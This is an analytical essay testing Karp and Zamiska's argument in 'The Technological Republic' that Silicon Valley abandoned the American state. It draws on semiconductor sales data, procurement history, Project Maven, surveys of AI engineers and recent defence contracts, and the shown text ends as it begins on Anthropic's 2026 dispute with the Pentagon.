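# Karp and Zamiska's argument that Silicon Valley abandoned its partnership with the American state

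## What Karp and Zamiska argue

In their book *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley grew out of work for the American state and its military, that its founders and engineers later left that work for consumer products, and that they now have a duty to return to it. Both work for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses.

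Karp co-founded Palantir in 2003 and is its chief executive. He has a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University in Frankfurt. Zamiska, also a lawyer, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Laleh Khalili notes in the London Review of Books that the company's seed money came from In-Q-Tel, which works as a venture capital fund for the CIA. Palantir began serving American defence and intelligence agencies in the years after the September 11 attacks. It also sells to businesses, which brought in nearly half of its revenue and have included Hershey's and Coca-Cola, according to *Alex Karp’s War for the West*, a hostile review published in The New Republic in February 2025. Karp and Zamiska therefore have a product to sell to the state they want others to serve, and Khalili calls their book, in effect, a sales brochure. This is a good reason to check their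 history closely, but it doesn't make the history wrong.

The preface is dated November 2024, and the American edition came out on 18 February 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Technological Republic*. It topped the New York Times bestseller list soon afterwards, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*. The book has eighteen short chapters in four parts. "The Software Century" sets out the history and the case for AI weapons, and "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind" tries to explain what went wrong. "The Engineering Mindset" describes how Palantir and similar companies run themselves, and "Rebuilding the Technological Republic" proposes remedies. Alex Priou, a mostly admiring reader, observes that the historical argument gives the book this structure, so much of its case depends on whether that history is accurate.

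### The partnership and the argument built on it

What Karp and Zamiska want back is the mid-twentieth-century partnership in which the US government funded, bought and directed much of the work of scientists and technology companies. Four undertakings usually stand for it:

- The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, organised research for the military during the Second World War.
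- The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb.
- DARPA, the military's agency for advanced research, began in 1958 as ARPA and funded the forerunner of the internet.
- Apollo, a programme of the space agency NASA, put the first people on the Moon in 1969.

Karp and Zamiska spread their argument over the preface and the opening chapter. Put in order, and as strongly as their text allows, it runs like this:

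1. **The state made the Valley's rise possible.** From the 1940s federal money supported research that led to new drugs, intercontinental rockets, satellites and the precursors of artificial intelligence. The Valley's first engineers worked on problems of industrial and national importance. The country gave the industry something less visible too, a political order that protects individual rights against the state, and the authors think the Valley could never have risen without it.

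2. **The Valley turned to consumers.** Founders who promised to change the world raised enormous sums and hired talented engineers to build photo-sharing apps, online advertising and food delivery. The cost lies in what those people did not build. Medicine, education and defence had to wait.

3. **The state retreated as well.** Washington and many allied governments scaled back their own work in space travel, military software and medical research, and trusted the private sector to come up with the next great technologies.

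4. **An "innovation gap" opened.** Companies follow consumer demand, and the market often fails to supply what a country most needs when it needs it. Once the state had stopped pursuing large breakthroughs, nobody was left to do so.

5. **AI makes closing the gap urgent.** Without it, the authors concede, the country might have muddled through for decades. They expect drone swarms and robots to dominate future battlefields, and they say that the engineers best able to build such weapons are the ones least willing to. Palantir restated the book in a short manifesto in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes its warning that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate whether to build AI weapons.

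6. **So the industry must rejoin the state.** The technology sector has, in their words, "an affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". They direct this at the "engineering elite", their name for the Valley's founders and leading engineers. They ask it to help defend the country and to help define a "national project", meaning the shared purposes and values that a country pursues together.

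The law professor Aaron Voloj Dessauer (2025), in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, describes the practical upshot of their argument as a new Manhattan Project, which would give the United States and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced AI weapons. Karp and Zamiska also want the government to borrow the working habits of software companies, such as caring about results more than appearances and giving authority to the people closest to a problem.

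Karp and Zamiska support the sixth step with two reasons. They argue that the Valley owes the state a debt for funding its beginnings, and that the country will lose its lead if its best engineers stay away. They also argue that the present arrangement is unfair, because engineers live under the protection of the American military and share none of its burdens. They tend to run these arguments together, which makes their rhetoric stronger, but an objection to one doesn't refute the others.

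Karp and Zamiska also argue that the state gains legitimacy from the partnership. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they say that a government that fails to keep its promises to the public risks a crisis of legitimacy. In the last century, American governments kept many of those promises through technology, which brought results such as medical advances and military strength. On this view, scientists who helped the government were also helping to sustain democratic institutions. Karp and Zamiska hold that if new technology makes a few people rich without improving the public's life, the public will eventually turn against both the companies and the politicians.

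Karp and Zamiska describe Silicon Valley and the state both withdrawing over the same period, although "abandonment" suggests that only one of them left. Their opening chapter does not settle whether either retreat caused the other. If the government cut back first, the engineers who went to work on consumer software look less like deserters than like people whose earlier work had lost its funding.

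### The evidence of "Lost Valley"

The first chapter, "Lost Valley", contains most of the historical evidence. Its main document is a letter that President Franklin Roosevelt sent to Bush in November 1944. Roosevelt called the wartime use of science a "unique experiment" and saw no reason why its lessons could not serve the country in peacetime. His aims included public health and national welfare, and Karp and Zamiska say the difficulty was how to move researchers from weapons back to civilian work. The partnership they admire was never only about arms, so their list of what the Valley neglected includes medicine and education as well as the military.

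Two further episodes show how close scientists and officials were. In March 1960, Joseph Licklider, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a paper on how people and computers might think together. The US Air Force supported the research behind it, and in 1962 the agency that would become DARPA hired him. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the White House called in the physicist Hans Bethe, an adviser to President Dwight Eisenhower. Within an hour, those at the meeting agreed on a way to revive the American space programme, and Eisenhower told an aide to see it done. NASA was founded in 1958.

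Scientists had prestige as well as access. In 1942 the magazine *Collier's*, which had nearly three million readers, introduced the little-known Bush as "the man who may win the war".

None of this happened in Silicon Valley. Licklider worked in Massachusetts and Bethe's meeting took place in Washington, so these stories support a claim about American science in general. The evidence about the Valley itself is shorter and, for the argument, better:

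- Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corporation, whose semiconductor division started in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s.
- For a time after the war, factories in Santa Clara County, the heart of the Valley, produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles.
- Lockheed Missile & Space, Westinghouse, Ford Aerospace and United Technologies employed thousands of people on weapons production in the Valley through the 1980s and into the 1990s.

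These facts make it hard to tell Silicon Valley's story as one of garages and private genius, the version Karp and Zamiska set out to correct. They also raise two difficulties for the later steps of the argument. First, the firms on the list are mostly arms makers and industrial companies, while the firms Karp and Zamiska accuse of turning away are Google, Amazon and Facebook. Lockheed did not give up missiles to make consumer software. If anything turned away, it was the region's supply of talent and money. Second, a founder who started a company in 1998 could fairly say that he had never been in the partnership. Karp and Zamiska's best answer is that he built on what the partnership left behind, above all the internet.

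The other difficulty is timing. If thousands of people in the Valley were still making weapons in the early 1990s, the partnership lasted about two decades after the cultural upheaval that Karp and Zamiska blame for its end. The upheaval could have had a delayed effect, since the students of the 1970s were running companies by the 1990s, but their argument depends on some such delay.

Karp and Zamiska try to trace the tradition much further back, to the founding of the republic. They point out that Thomas Jefferson designed sundials, Benjamin Franklin did serious research on electricity, and James Madison dissected a weasel and took nearly forty measurements to test a French theory that American animals were degenerate versions of European ones. Priou is right to find this unconvincing, because a taste for tinkering among politicians is not a policy of state-directed research. He adds that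 the Constitution's patent clause gives inventors private rights in their inventions and requires nothing from them in return. He concludes that Karp and Zamiska are calling for a return to an industrial-age arrangement that they have mistaken for the country's original design. This objection does not much weaken their argument, which depends only on the period from the 1940s on.

### Why the Valley turned, on their account

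Karp and Zamiska's explanation is mainly cultural. They argue that after the Second World War, the interests and political instincts of an educated elite drifted away from those of the rest of the country. What they call a systematic attack on any conception of American or Western identity followed in the 1960s and 1970s. They partly defend that attack, writing that the dismantling of an old system of privilege was "rightly begun". But they object that nobody replaced that system with a shared identity or common values, which left the next generation with little idea of what it stood for beyond what it opposed.

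The makers of the personal computer came out of that world, and Karp and Zamiska say many of them doubted that the nation deserved their allegiance. The chapter on the Valley's hacker culture centers on Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. According to Robbins in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, Jobs wanted computers to free the individual from dependence on corporations and governments. In other passages, which appear in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Alex Karp's Technopolitik* (2025), Karp and Zamiska extend the charge to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who they say cared about creating things apart from any political purpose, and to Google, whose motto "Don't be evil" committed it only to avoiding evil.

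The programmers who came later had less to rebel against. Karp and Zamiska write that they had never experienced a war or real social upheaval, and that many had never met anyone who had served in the military. The United States fought long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan during those years, but with volunteers, and the 2026 manifesto suggests moving away from an all-volunteer force so that everyone shares the risk. Karp and Zamiska also blame fear of disapproval, since programmers could build another app instead of upsetting their friends by working for the military. *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025), a sympathetic review in Quillette, opens with the best-known case of such pressure. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military surveillance imagery, and the company gave up the work.

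Karp and Zamiska argue that when belief disappeared, the market took its place. Their main example, in a chapter titled "Lost in Toyland", is the online toy shop eToys. According to Robbins, eToys was valued at 10 billion dollars after it filed to go public in 1999, but its share price then fell from 84 dollars to nine cents, and it went bankrupt in 2001. Karp and Zamiska see the company as typical of a whole generation's "shallowness". They say founders set out to fix the small annoyances of their own comfortable lives, such as hailing a taxi or ordering dinner, and built products that let well-educated people feel richer than they were. They also point out that in 2011, when Palantir was sending engineers to Kandahar in Afghanistan, investors' favourite company was Zynga, which made a game about running a farm.

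eToys is an odd choice, though. Investors did pour money into it, which supports the point about misdirected capital, but the same investors destroyed it within about two years. Nor are the authors against commerce as such. In a passage near the end of the book, which Econlib quotes, they hope to reconcile the free market with people's desire for some collective endeavour. They even admit that the isolation of modern life helped firms like theirs to recruit people who wanted more than a job in finance or consulting.

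The conservative columnist George F. Will says the rise of Silicon Valley is a symptom of the nation's declining cultural confidence. Several reviewers who like the book's aims still find its account of the cause thin. Robbins complains that Karp and Zamiska are vague about who did what, and wanted some theory of why young engineers turned away from the state. Tanner Greer, in American Affairs' *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, says they hold up earlier generations of technologists as models without examining the religious, social and economic setting that produced them. *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), in The American Conservative, makes the most damaging objection, pointing out that the book has no real criticism of American foreign policy over the past three decades. An engineer who declined military work in 2005 may have lacked belief in the nation, but may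 also have been reacting to the war in Iraq.

In the opening chapter, Karp and Zamiska also write that dysfunction inside government agencies created barriers that seemed insurmountable to young companies. They do not develop this explanation there, and when they list the "fundamental causes" of the turn a paragraph later, they name only the elite's drift from the country and the engineers' distance from its troubles.

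That omission lets critics explain the turn by markets and by procurement, the rules under which a government buys goods and services. On their account, consumer products paid well and the Pentagon was a miserable customer, so the turn could have happened without any loss of faith. The partnership may also never have ended, and technology companies may have kept working for the government while the public focused on their apps. Or the history may be right and the duty still not follow. The New Republic's reviewer takes this view, accepting the Valley's Cold War origins as "broadly true" but calling the obligation that Karp and Zamiska derive from them "question-begging".

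## When and why the Valley turned to consumer markets

Historians date the semiconductor industry's move towards civilian customers to the early and mid-1960s, before most of the upheaval that Karp and Zamiska blame for the turn to consumers. Chips are a good test of the book's dates because they gave Silicon Valley its name and the Commerce Department kept figures on what the government bought. Chip sales show that an industry could come to rely less on the state for ordinary reasons, though they can't settle what happened to software companies thirty years later.

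### How the chipmakers found other customers

An integrated circuit puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. When the first ones went on sale, hardly anyone outside government wanted them. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that IBM, the largest private customer of every major chipmaker, decided not to use them in its new 360 computers. Two government decisions brought them into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for Apollo would use them, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

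The first orders were small. In February 1962 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory that designed the Apollo computer bought 100 circuits from Fairchild at $43.50 each, and by late April it was paying $29.10, according to EEJournal. The project eventually needed 200,000, according to the Computer History Museum. FedTech's *how government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) repeats an estimate that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. That may be right for 1964, but it can't be right for 1965. According to the Computer History Museum, the whole government bought 72 per cent that year, and Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer.

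These purchases helped make chips cheap. Early components often cost more than $100, but by late 1965 a manufacturer could buy a simple circuit for about a dollar, according to Electronics World's *integrated circuit industry* (1965). In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor business and co-invented the integrated circuit, credited the armed services with supplying "the market and the motivation" for companies to finish developing it. This supports the first step of Karp and Zamiska's argument, that the state made the Valley's rise possible. But the low prices brought in other customers, and the state soon became a minor one.

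Slomovic gives the figures for all semiconductors, single transistors included, in the dollars of each year:

| Year | Total US shipments ($ million) | Shipments to the government ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 1960 | 542 | 258 | 48% |
| 1964 | 676 | 192 | 28% |
| 1967 | 1,107 | 303 | 27% |
| 1971 | 1,519 | 193 | 13% |
| 1973 | 3,458 | 201 | 6% |
| 1977 | 4,583 | 536 | 12% |

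The government's share of purchases fell faster for integrated circuits alone. The government bought all of them in 1962, for $4 million, and 37 per cent of them in 1968, for $115 million.

Fairchild began the shift, according to *Silicon for industry* (Lecuyer 1999). It hired engineers from the computer and consumer electronics industries to design uses for its products, and it copied mass-production methods from carmakers. In 1963 it opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong. *From tubes to chips*, Kenneth Flamm's review of Lecuyer's later book *Making Silicon Valley* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that in 1964 Fairchild began selling versions of a rival's circuits at half the rival's price, betting that its costs would fall below what it charged.

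In that book Lecuyer traces the change largely to the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cut budgets in the early 1960s and made suppliers compete for contracts that had once gone to a single company. Heinrich (2002), in *Cold War Armory*, a history of military contracting in the Valley, describes the effect on Varian Associates, which made microwave tubes for radar. The military accounted for 65 per cent of Varian's business when the Pentagon reduced its orders in 1963. The company lost $1 million the next year and scrambled for civilian customers. The lost orders are enough to explain that search, without any loss of faith in the nation. Varian did badly with civilian customers and later built its military sales back up to 60 per cent.

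Flamm thinks Lecuyer neglects foreign competition. By 1959 Japanese companies were making more transistors a year than American companies, and more than half of the Japanese transistors went into radios. So a large consumer market already existed, and American chipmakers who ignored it would have left it to foreign competitors.

Fairchild's managers had early misgivings about the state. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Berlin 2001) reports that they disliked direct government contracts, which made up only about 5 per cent of the laboratory's effort in 1962. Noyce's objections were practical. He thought few army officers could judge semiconductor research, and, as Heinrich explains, Fairchild would have lost exclusive rights to its inventions if it took government money. But he was willing to sell parts for nuclear missiles to the military.

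When the chipmakers of the 1960s and 1970s turned to civilian markets, they sold mostly to other businesses rather than to consumers. Military and aerospace buyers took half of American semiconductors in 1960 and a tenth in 1979, according to estimates that Slomovic reproduces, which leave out companies such as IBM that made chips for their own use. The share going into consumer products rose from 5 per cent to 28 per cent over the same period, while computers and industrial equipment together took about two-thirds of sales in 1979. The photo-sharing apps that Karp and Zamiska criticize came much later, from different companies.

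### Three meanings of "abandoned"

A fall in the military's share of chip sales is weak evidence that suppliers left. If the military starts as the only customer, buying 100 chips a year, and still buys 100 when total sales have grown to 1,000, its share drops from 100 per cent to 10 without any supplier leaving.

The real figures come close to this. If the government had spent as much on semiconductors in 1973 as it did in 1960, its share would have been about 7.5 per cent instead of 5.8. Growth in civilian sales therefore accounts for almost all of the decline. The rest came from lower government spending, which fell by a quarter between 1960 and 1964 and by more than a third between 1967 and 1971. The first cut fits McNamara's reforms. The second overlaps with Richard Nixon's defence cuts, which History News Network's *Silicon Valley Was and Is The Child of the Military-Industrial Complex*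 connects with the Valley's first major bust.

"Abandoned" could mean that the old suppliers quit, that new companies never joined, or that civilian demand outgrew the state's. The sales figures establish the third, which is little reason to blame anyone. Establishing either of the other two would require evidence about companies.

Few of the old suppliers quit defence work willingly. Lockheed's missile division in Sunnyvale grew from 200 employees in 1956 to 25,000 in 1964 and still had 20,000 in 1990. The eight contractors Heinrich lists for that year together employed about 43,000 people in the Valley. After the Cold War, the government cut its orders, and many of these companies then tried to find civilian work. They failed because they knew how to build small numbers of very expensive products for a customer that cared little about cost. Watkins-Johnson, which made electronic warfare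 equipment, closed its defence business in 1997 after failing to win major new contracts. Lockheed wanted to sell satellite images commercially, but the Pentagon and the Commerce Department refused it a licence.

The chipmakers came closer to abandoning the state. By the late 1970s the armed forces were struggling to get the most advanced chips, and in 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to develop its own. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stayed out, citing the secrecy rules that might come with it. Slomovic lists other reasons why such companies had grown reluctant: military chips had to survive extremes of temperature and radiation, suppliers had to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service, and the size of orders was hard to predict. Some suppliers did turn the state down, as Karp and Zamiska say, but they did so because of the terms of the work.

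Whether new companies joined depends on the decade. AMD, founded in 1969, made 30 per cent of its integrated circuit sales to military and aerospace contractors in 1978. In the 1980s LSI Logic, a start-up that designed custom chips, came to earn more than a fifth of its revenue from military work. Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics, which made powerful desktop computers, both grew out of university research that DARPA funded. Sources disagree about the military's role in Intel's microprocessors. Khalili writes in the London Review of Books that the Pentagon helped invent them. Heinrich, who used Intel's archives, says an Intel team invented the microprocessor in 1971 for a Japanese calculator company and that the military gave Intel's microprocessor programmes no research support. Even so, in 1980 Intel let a government weapons laboratory use one of its designs for free, and a hardened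 version of that chip went into the guidance system of the Pershing II missile.

The charge of never joining the partnership with the state therefore fits the internet companies of the 1990s and 2000s much better than the Valley before them. That claim is narrower and easier to defend than "Silicon Valley has lost its way", the first sentence of the book's first chapter.

Silicon Valley never led some parts of the partnership it is said to have abandoned. The Manhattan Project's main sites were in New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington State, while the Bay Area's electronics companies spent the war making vacuum tubes for radar and jamming equipment. The Valley was a supplier to Apollo but did not lead it. MIT designed the guidance computer, which used chips from Fairchild, and the Palo Alto laboratory of Philco, then part of Ford, won the contract to build and staff mission control in Houston.

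### Culture, markets or the state

The dates are evidence against culture as the original cause. Fairchild was courting civilian buyers by 1963 or 1964, before the largest protests against the Vietnam War. Weapons work in the Valley also continued after the upheaval that followed. At the height of Ronald Reagan's military build-up in the 1980s, Santa Clara County received almost $5 billion a year in military contracts, the third-highest total of any American county. Defence companies employed up to a quarter of the region's workforce during that decade, according to Heinrich. The book's own dates require culture to have had a delayed effect, and given how long weapons work continued, that effect must have been very slow or have acted on different people.

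Disapproval may well have influenced individual engineers more than companies. In 1991, when protesters against the Gulf War targeted Lockheed, a spokesperson for AMD worried about publicity that would make the company look like a major military contractor. AMD was then the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits. Embarrassment had changed how the company talked about itself but not its sales. A young programmer with several job offers can avoid disapproval far more easily by choosing a different job. *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026), a critical essay in Liberties, interprets the book as saying that engineers chose food delivery and social media partly because such projects seemed ideologically neutral. That is plausible for the 2000s, but the same jobs also paid well, and Karp and Zamiska offer little evidence to separate the two motives.

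The economic explanation has a clearer mechanism. In the 1970s the cost of developing a new memory chip rose so steeply that companies could recover it only by making at least 100,000 identical units. Customers who wanted small batches of special parts became a distraction. National Semiconductor, one of the Valley's largest chipmakers, increased its sales tenfold over the decade, after inflation, mostly by selling standard parts to everyone else. Stock options also favored large markets, since they rewarded engineers who left to start companies that might grow fast. The incentive to sell to a mass market is even stronger in software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make and a product with a hundred million users can repay almost any investment.

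Still, big civilian markets don't explain why a company would refuse the government as an additional customer. Heinrich counts venture capital among the causes of the Valley's rise, and the start-ups of the 1980s sold to both civilians and the military. Something else must have made selling to the government not worth the trouble for later companies.

Much of that trouble came from procurement. Military standards caused delays. Intel released its 8086 microprocessor in June 1978, and the military version came out two years later, when civilian customers already had the next model. The government had also become less willing to take risks. In the 1950s and 1960s it had tried new products from new firms and paid several of them to try different approaches to the same problem. By 1988, Slomovic wrote, dealings had become more adversarial, with audits and formal guarantees, and officials avoided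 untested companies because a failure would bring cost overruns and bad publicity.

In 1993, after the Cold War ended, Les Aspin, the defence secretary, and his deputy William Perry invited the heads of the leading contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. In *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, writes that they told their guests the federal budget would not support them all. Accounts of how the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often begin with this dinner, known as the "Last Supper", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Perry knew the Valley well, having founded a Sunnyvale company in 1964 that wrote software for military reconnaissance. After the dinner, contractors merged, and five prime contractors came to dominate the business. Lockheed's merger with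 Martin Marietta created the largest defence company in the world.

A founder looking for customers in 1998 therefore faced a smaller defence market and a few large companies that knew its rules. The timing fits this explanation better than the cultural one, because the defence mergers came just as the web was opening a huge consumer market.

Palantir's history is the best evidence for the governmental explanation. If lack of belief had been the main obstacle, a company that badly wanted military work should have got it easily. In 2016 Palantir successfully sued the Army, which planned to develop its own system for analysing intelligence data even though Palantir already sold one. SpaceX had earlier sued the Air Force over military satellite launches. According to the London Review of Books, two officials from the Pentagon's innovation unit later wrote that the lawsuits were pushing the department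 to rethink how it buys. Both companies had billionaire founders who could pay for litigation, whereas a start-up with twenty employees would more likely have gone back to building consumer apps.

Karp and Zamiska deserve credit for naming government dysfunction, probably the best-supported cause in their opening chapter, but they do little with it. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, wanted examples of how Palantir got through the long evaluations and internal politics of selling to large organisations, and didn't find them. Such examples would have been more useful than another chapter on the loss of belief, though they would have shifted some of the blame from the engineers to the buyer.

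Larger markets and a difficult customer are enough to explain the chipmakers' turn to consumer markets. All three causes pushed the internet companies in the same direction, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Culture probably had the most influence on which jobs individual engineers would consider, but it doesn't explain well what the region as a whole produced.

### What the book's charts can show

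Karp and Zamiska include several charts relevant to this history, one of which plots defence spending as a share of GDP in the United States and Europe from 1960 to 2022. As in the invented chip example, the share can fall while spending rises, so long as the economy grows faster. Even a real cut would be evidence about the state's demand, not about how willing the Valley was to supply it. If anything, such a chart supports the view that the government retreated first.

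Another gives the percentage of Harvard graduates who went into finance or consulting from 1971 to 2022. It begins after the 1960s, so it has no baseline from before the cultural break. Karp and Zamiska's complaint is also about engineers who chose Google over Lockheed, and a graduate who joins a bank is lost to both. A rise in the percentage would be equally consistent with a loss of national purpose and with rising pay on Wall Street.

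A third chart shows how many members of Congress have served in the military. That number would have fallen after the draft ended in 1973, regardless of what anyone believed about the nation. To test the thesis, Karp and Zamiska would need to show what share of the Valley's engineers or venture capital went into government work in each decade, which none of the book's fifteen figures does.

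## Whether technology companies stopped working for the government

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were all selling to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies well before *The Technological Republic* came out, so the claim that the technology giants long avoided government work is false if taken literally. There is better support for the narrower claim that Google's engineers forced the company out of a military AI project on moral grounds in 2018, and that for several years the Pentagon could not count on one of the world's best AI companies.

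### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven, its software for analysing drone footage, in 2017, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned, according to *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Google let the contract run out and published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with those principles.

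Google's withdrawal is the best evidence Karp and Zamiska have. The company left because its staff objected to what the software was for. Procurement can't explain the decision, since Google had already won the contract and was doing the work.

In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to court technology companies, which also suggests that it had trouble finding suppliers. But this was three years before the Maven protest, and the office would have been just as useful if the trouble was slow and complicated contracting. In 2016 the Pentagon set up an advisory board to bring in the Valley's methods and chose Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, to lead it. His appointment is evidence against a deep estrangement.

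Google's refusal was also partial. When Pichai announced the principles, he said the company would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google's competitors did not follow it. Some Microsoft employees asked the company to abandon its own bid for JEDI, but it carried on and won the contract in October 2019. Oracle had already sued over the rules of the competition, and Amazon sued over the result. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had stayed out of the Pentagon's largest cloud contracts for about four years. Palantir, meanwhile, took over much of the work on Maven.

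### What the large companies sold to the state

Technology companies have done much other work for the government. Oracle took its name from a CIA project in the 1970s. In-Q-Tel, the CIA-linked fund that gave Palantir its seed money, also invested in Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought in 2004 and turned into Google Earth. Amazon won a cloud contract with the CIA in 2013, reportedly worth $600 million. In 2020 the agency chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for its next round of cloud work.

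The anthropologist Roberto González tried to total the largest of these deals in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project. He found that the five largest military and intelligence contracts that big technology firms won in the years up to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and spending can fall far short of it. In 2021, for example, Microsoft agreed to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets under a contract worth up to almost $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers complained that early versions made them ill, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons start-up, with most of that money unspent. González's total is good evidence that the companies wanted the work, but weak evidence of how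 much they did.

Aiken and colleagues cite another analysis, of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020, which found no systemic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington.

Karp and Zamiska can reasonably reply that in the mid-century partnership the government chose the problems and scientists worked on them. A cloud contract mostly sells the government a service that the company had already developed for businesses, and it need not take the best engineers away from advertising or shopping. It is also a small part of the business, since the four companies share the $9 billion ceiling over several years, whereas Amazon alone had revenue of more than $500 billion in 2022. The companies never stopped working for the government, but that work seldom determined what they built, and critics would have had much less to correct if Karp and Zamiska had claimed only this.

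### What engineers told researchers

A few thousand people at one company objected strongly to Maven. To find out how common their view was, Aiken and colleagues surveyed AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people who worked at American AI companies, and 160 replied.

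The main question was whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive about working on an AI project" with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered it, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Respondents on the West Coast did not differ significantly from those on the East Coast, which is weak evidence against the idea that Silicon Valley has a unique culture of refusal.

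The answers depended heavily on what the project was for. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for, and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Of the 21 people asked about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing. Of the 19 asked about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42 per cent, or eight people, were willing. These groups are very small, but the difference in average willingness between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. The most common objection, which 59 per cent gave in their own words, was a fear of doing harm.

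About 4 per cent of the people invited replied, and they may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers removed references to defence from some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring, but they called the results only a first step.

A larger survey by RAND in 2021 had similar results. According to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys, RAND received 1,178 responses from software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Only about 1 per cent of the people RAND approached replied. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without human supervision.

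Managers seem to have fewer qualms. Bowne's doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), reports a survey of 111 people who make business decisions at AI firms. About 65 per cent were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their products for lethal purposes, and 11 per cent were uncomfortable. Fewer than 4 per cent agreed that a Pentagon contract would hurt their company's image. But 88 per cent agreed at least somewhat that competing for a Pentagon contract took more time and trouble than competing for a commercial one, and 79 per cent agreed at least somewhat that it cost more to carry out. Bowne concludes that ethical worries affect a firm's decision less than the difficulty and expense of the contract. One executive at a large software company preferred a Pentagon contract to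 an equally large one from a retailer, because it would persuade other customers that the company's products were secure.

Firms interested in defence may have been more likely to respond to Bowne, so the 65 per cent could be too high for the industry as a whole. But the gap between 88 per cent and 4 per cent is very wide and supports the explanation that Karp and Zamiska mention and then drop. The engineers' answers fit their argument somewhat better, because engineers were less willing to do work meant for the battlefield. But in 2020, two years after Maven, only a minority rejected military work outright.

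### The return to defence

The industry was already moving back towards the military while Karp and Zamiska were finishing the book. Venture investment in American defence start-ups rose roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. The exact figure depends on which companies count as defence companies, since many also sell to civilians, but nobody disputes that investment rose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed a blanket ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In November 2024, the date on the book's preface, Palantir itself announced that it would supply American defence and intelligence agencies with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

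On 4 February 2025, two weeks before the book went on sale, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website. In June the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million.

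The book can't have caused much of this, because the rise in investment and Google's change of policy both came before it was published. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, competition with China and the money on offer are more likely causes. If the companies had stayed away because they lacked belief in the nation, their quick return would be odd unless that belief had also returned.

### Anthropic and the terms of use

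Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing so far to a test of the book's warning that AI companies might withhold their models from the military.

The armed forces were already using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven software, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was therefore supplying a successor to the project that Google's staff had refused to work on. Its contracts ruled out two uses, which the appeals court opinion calls "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

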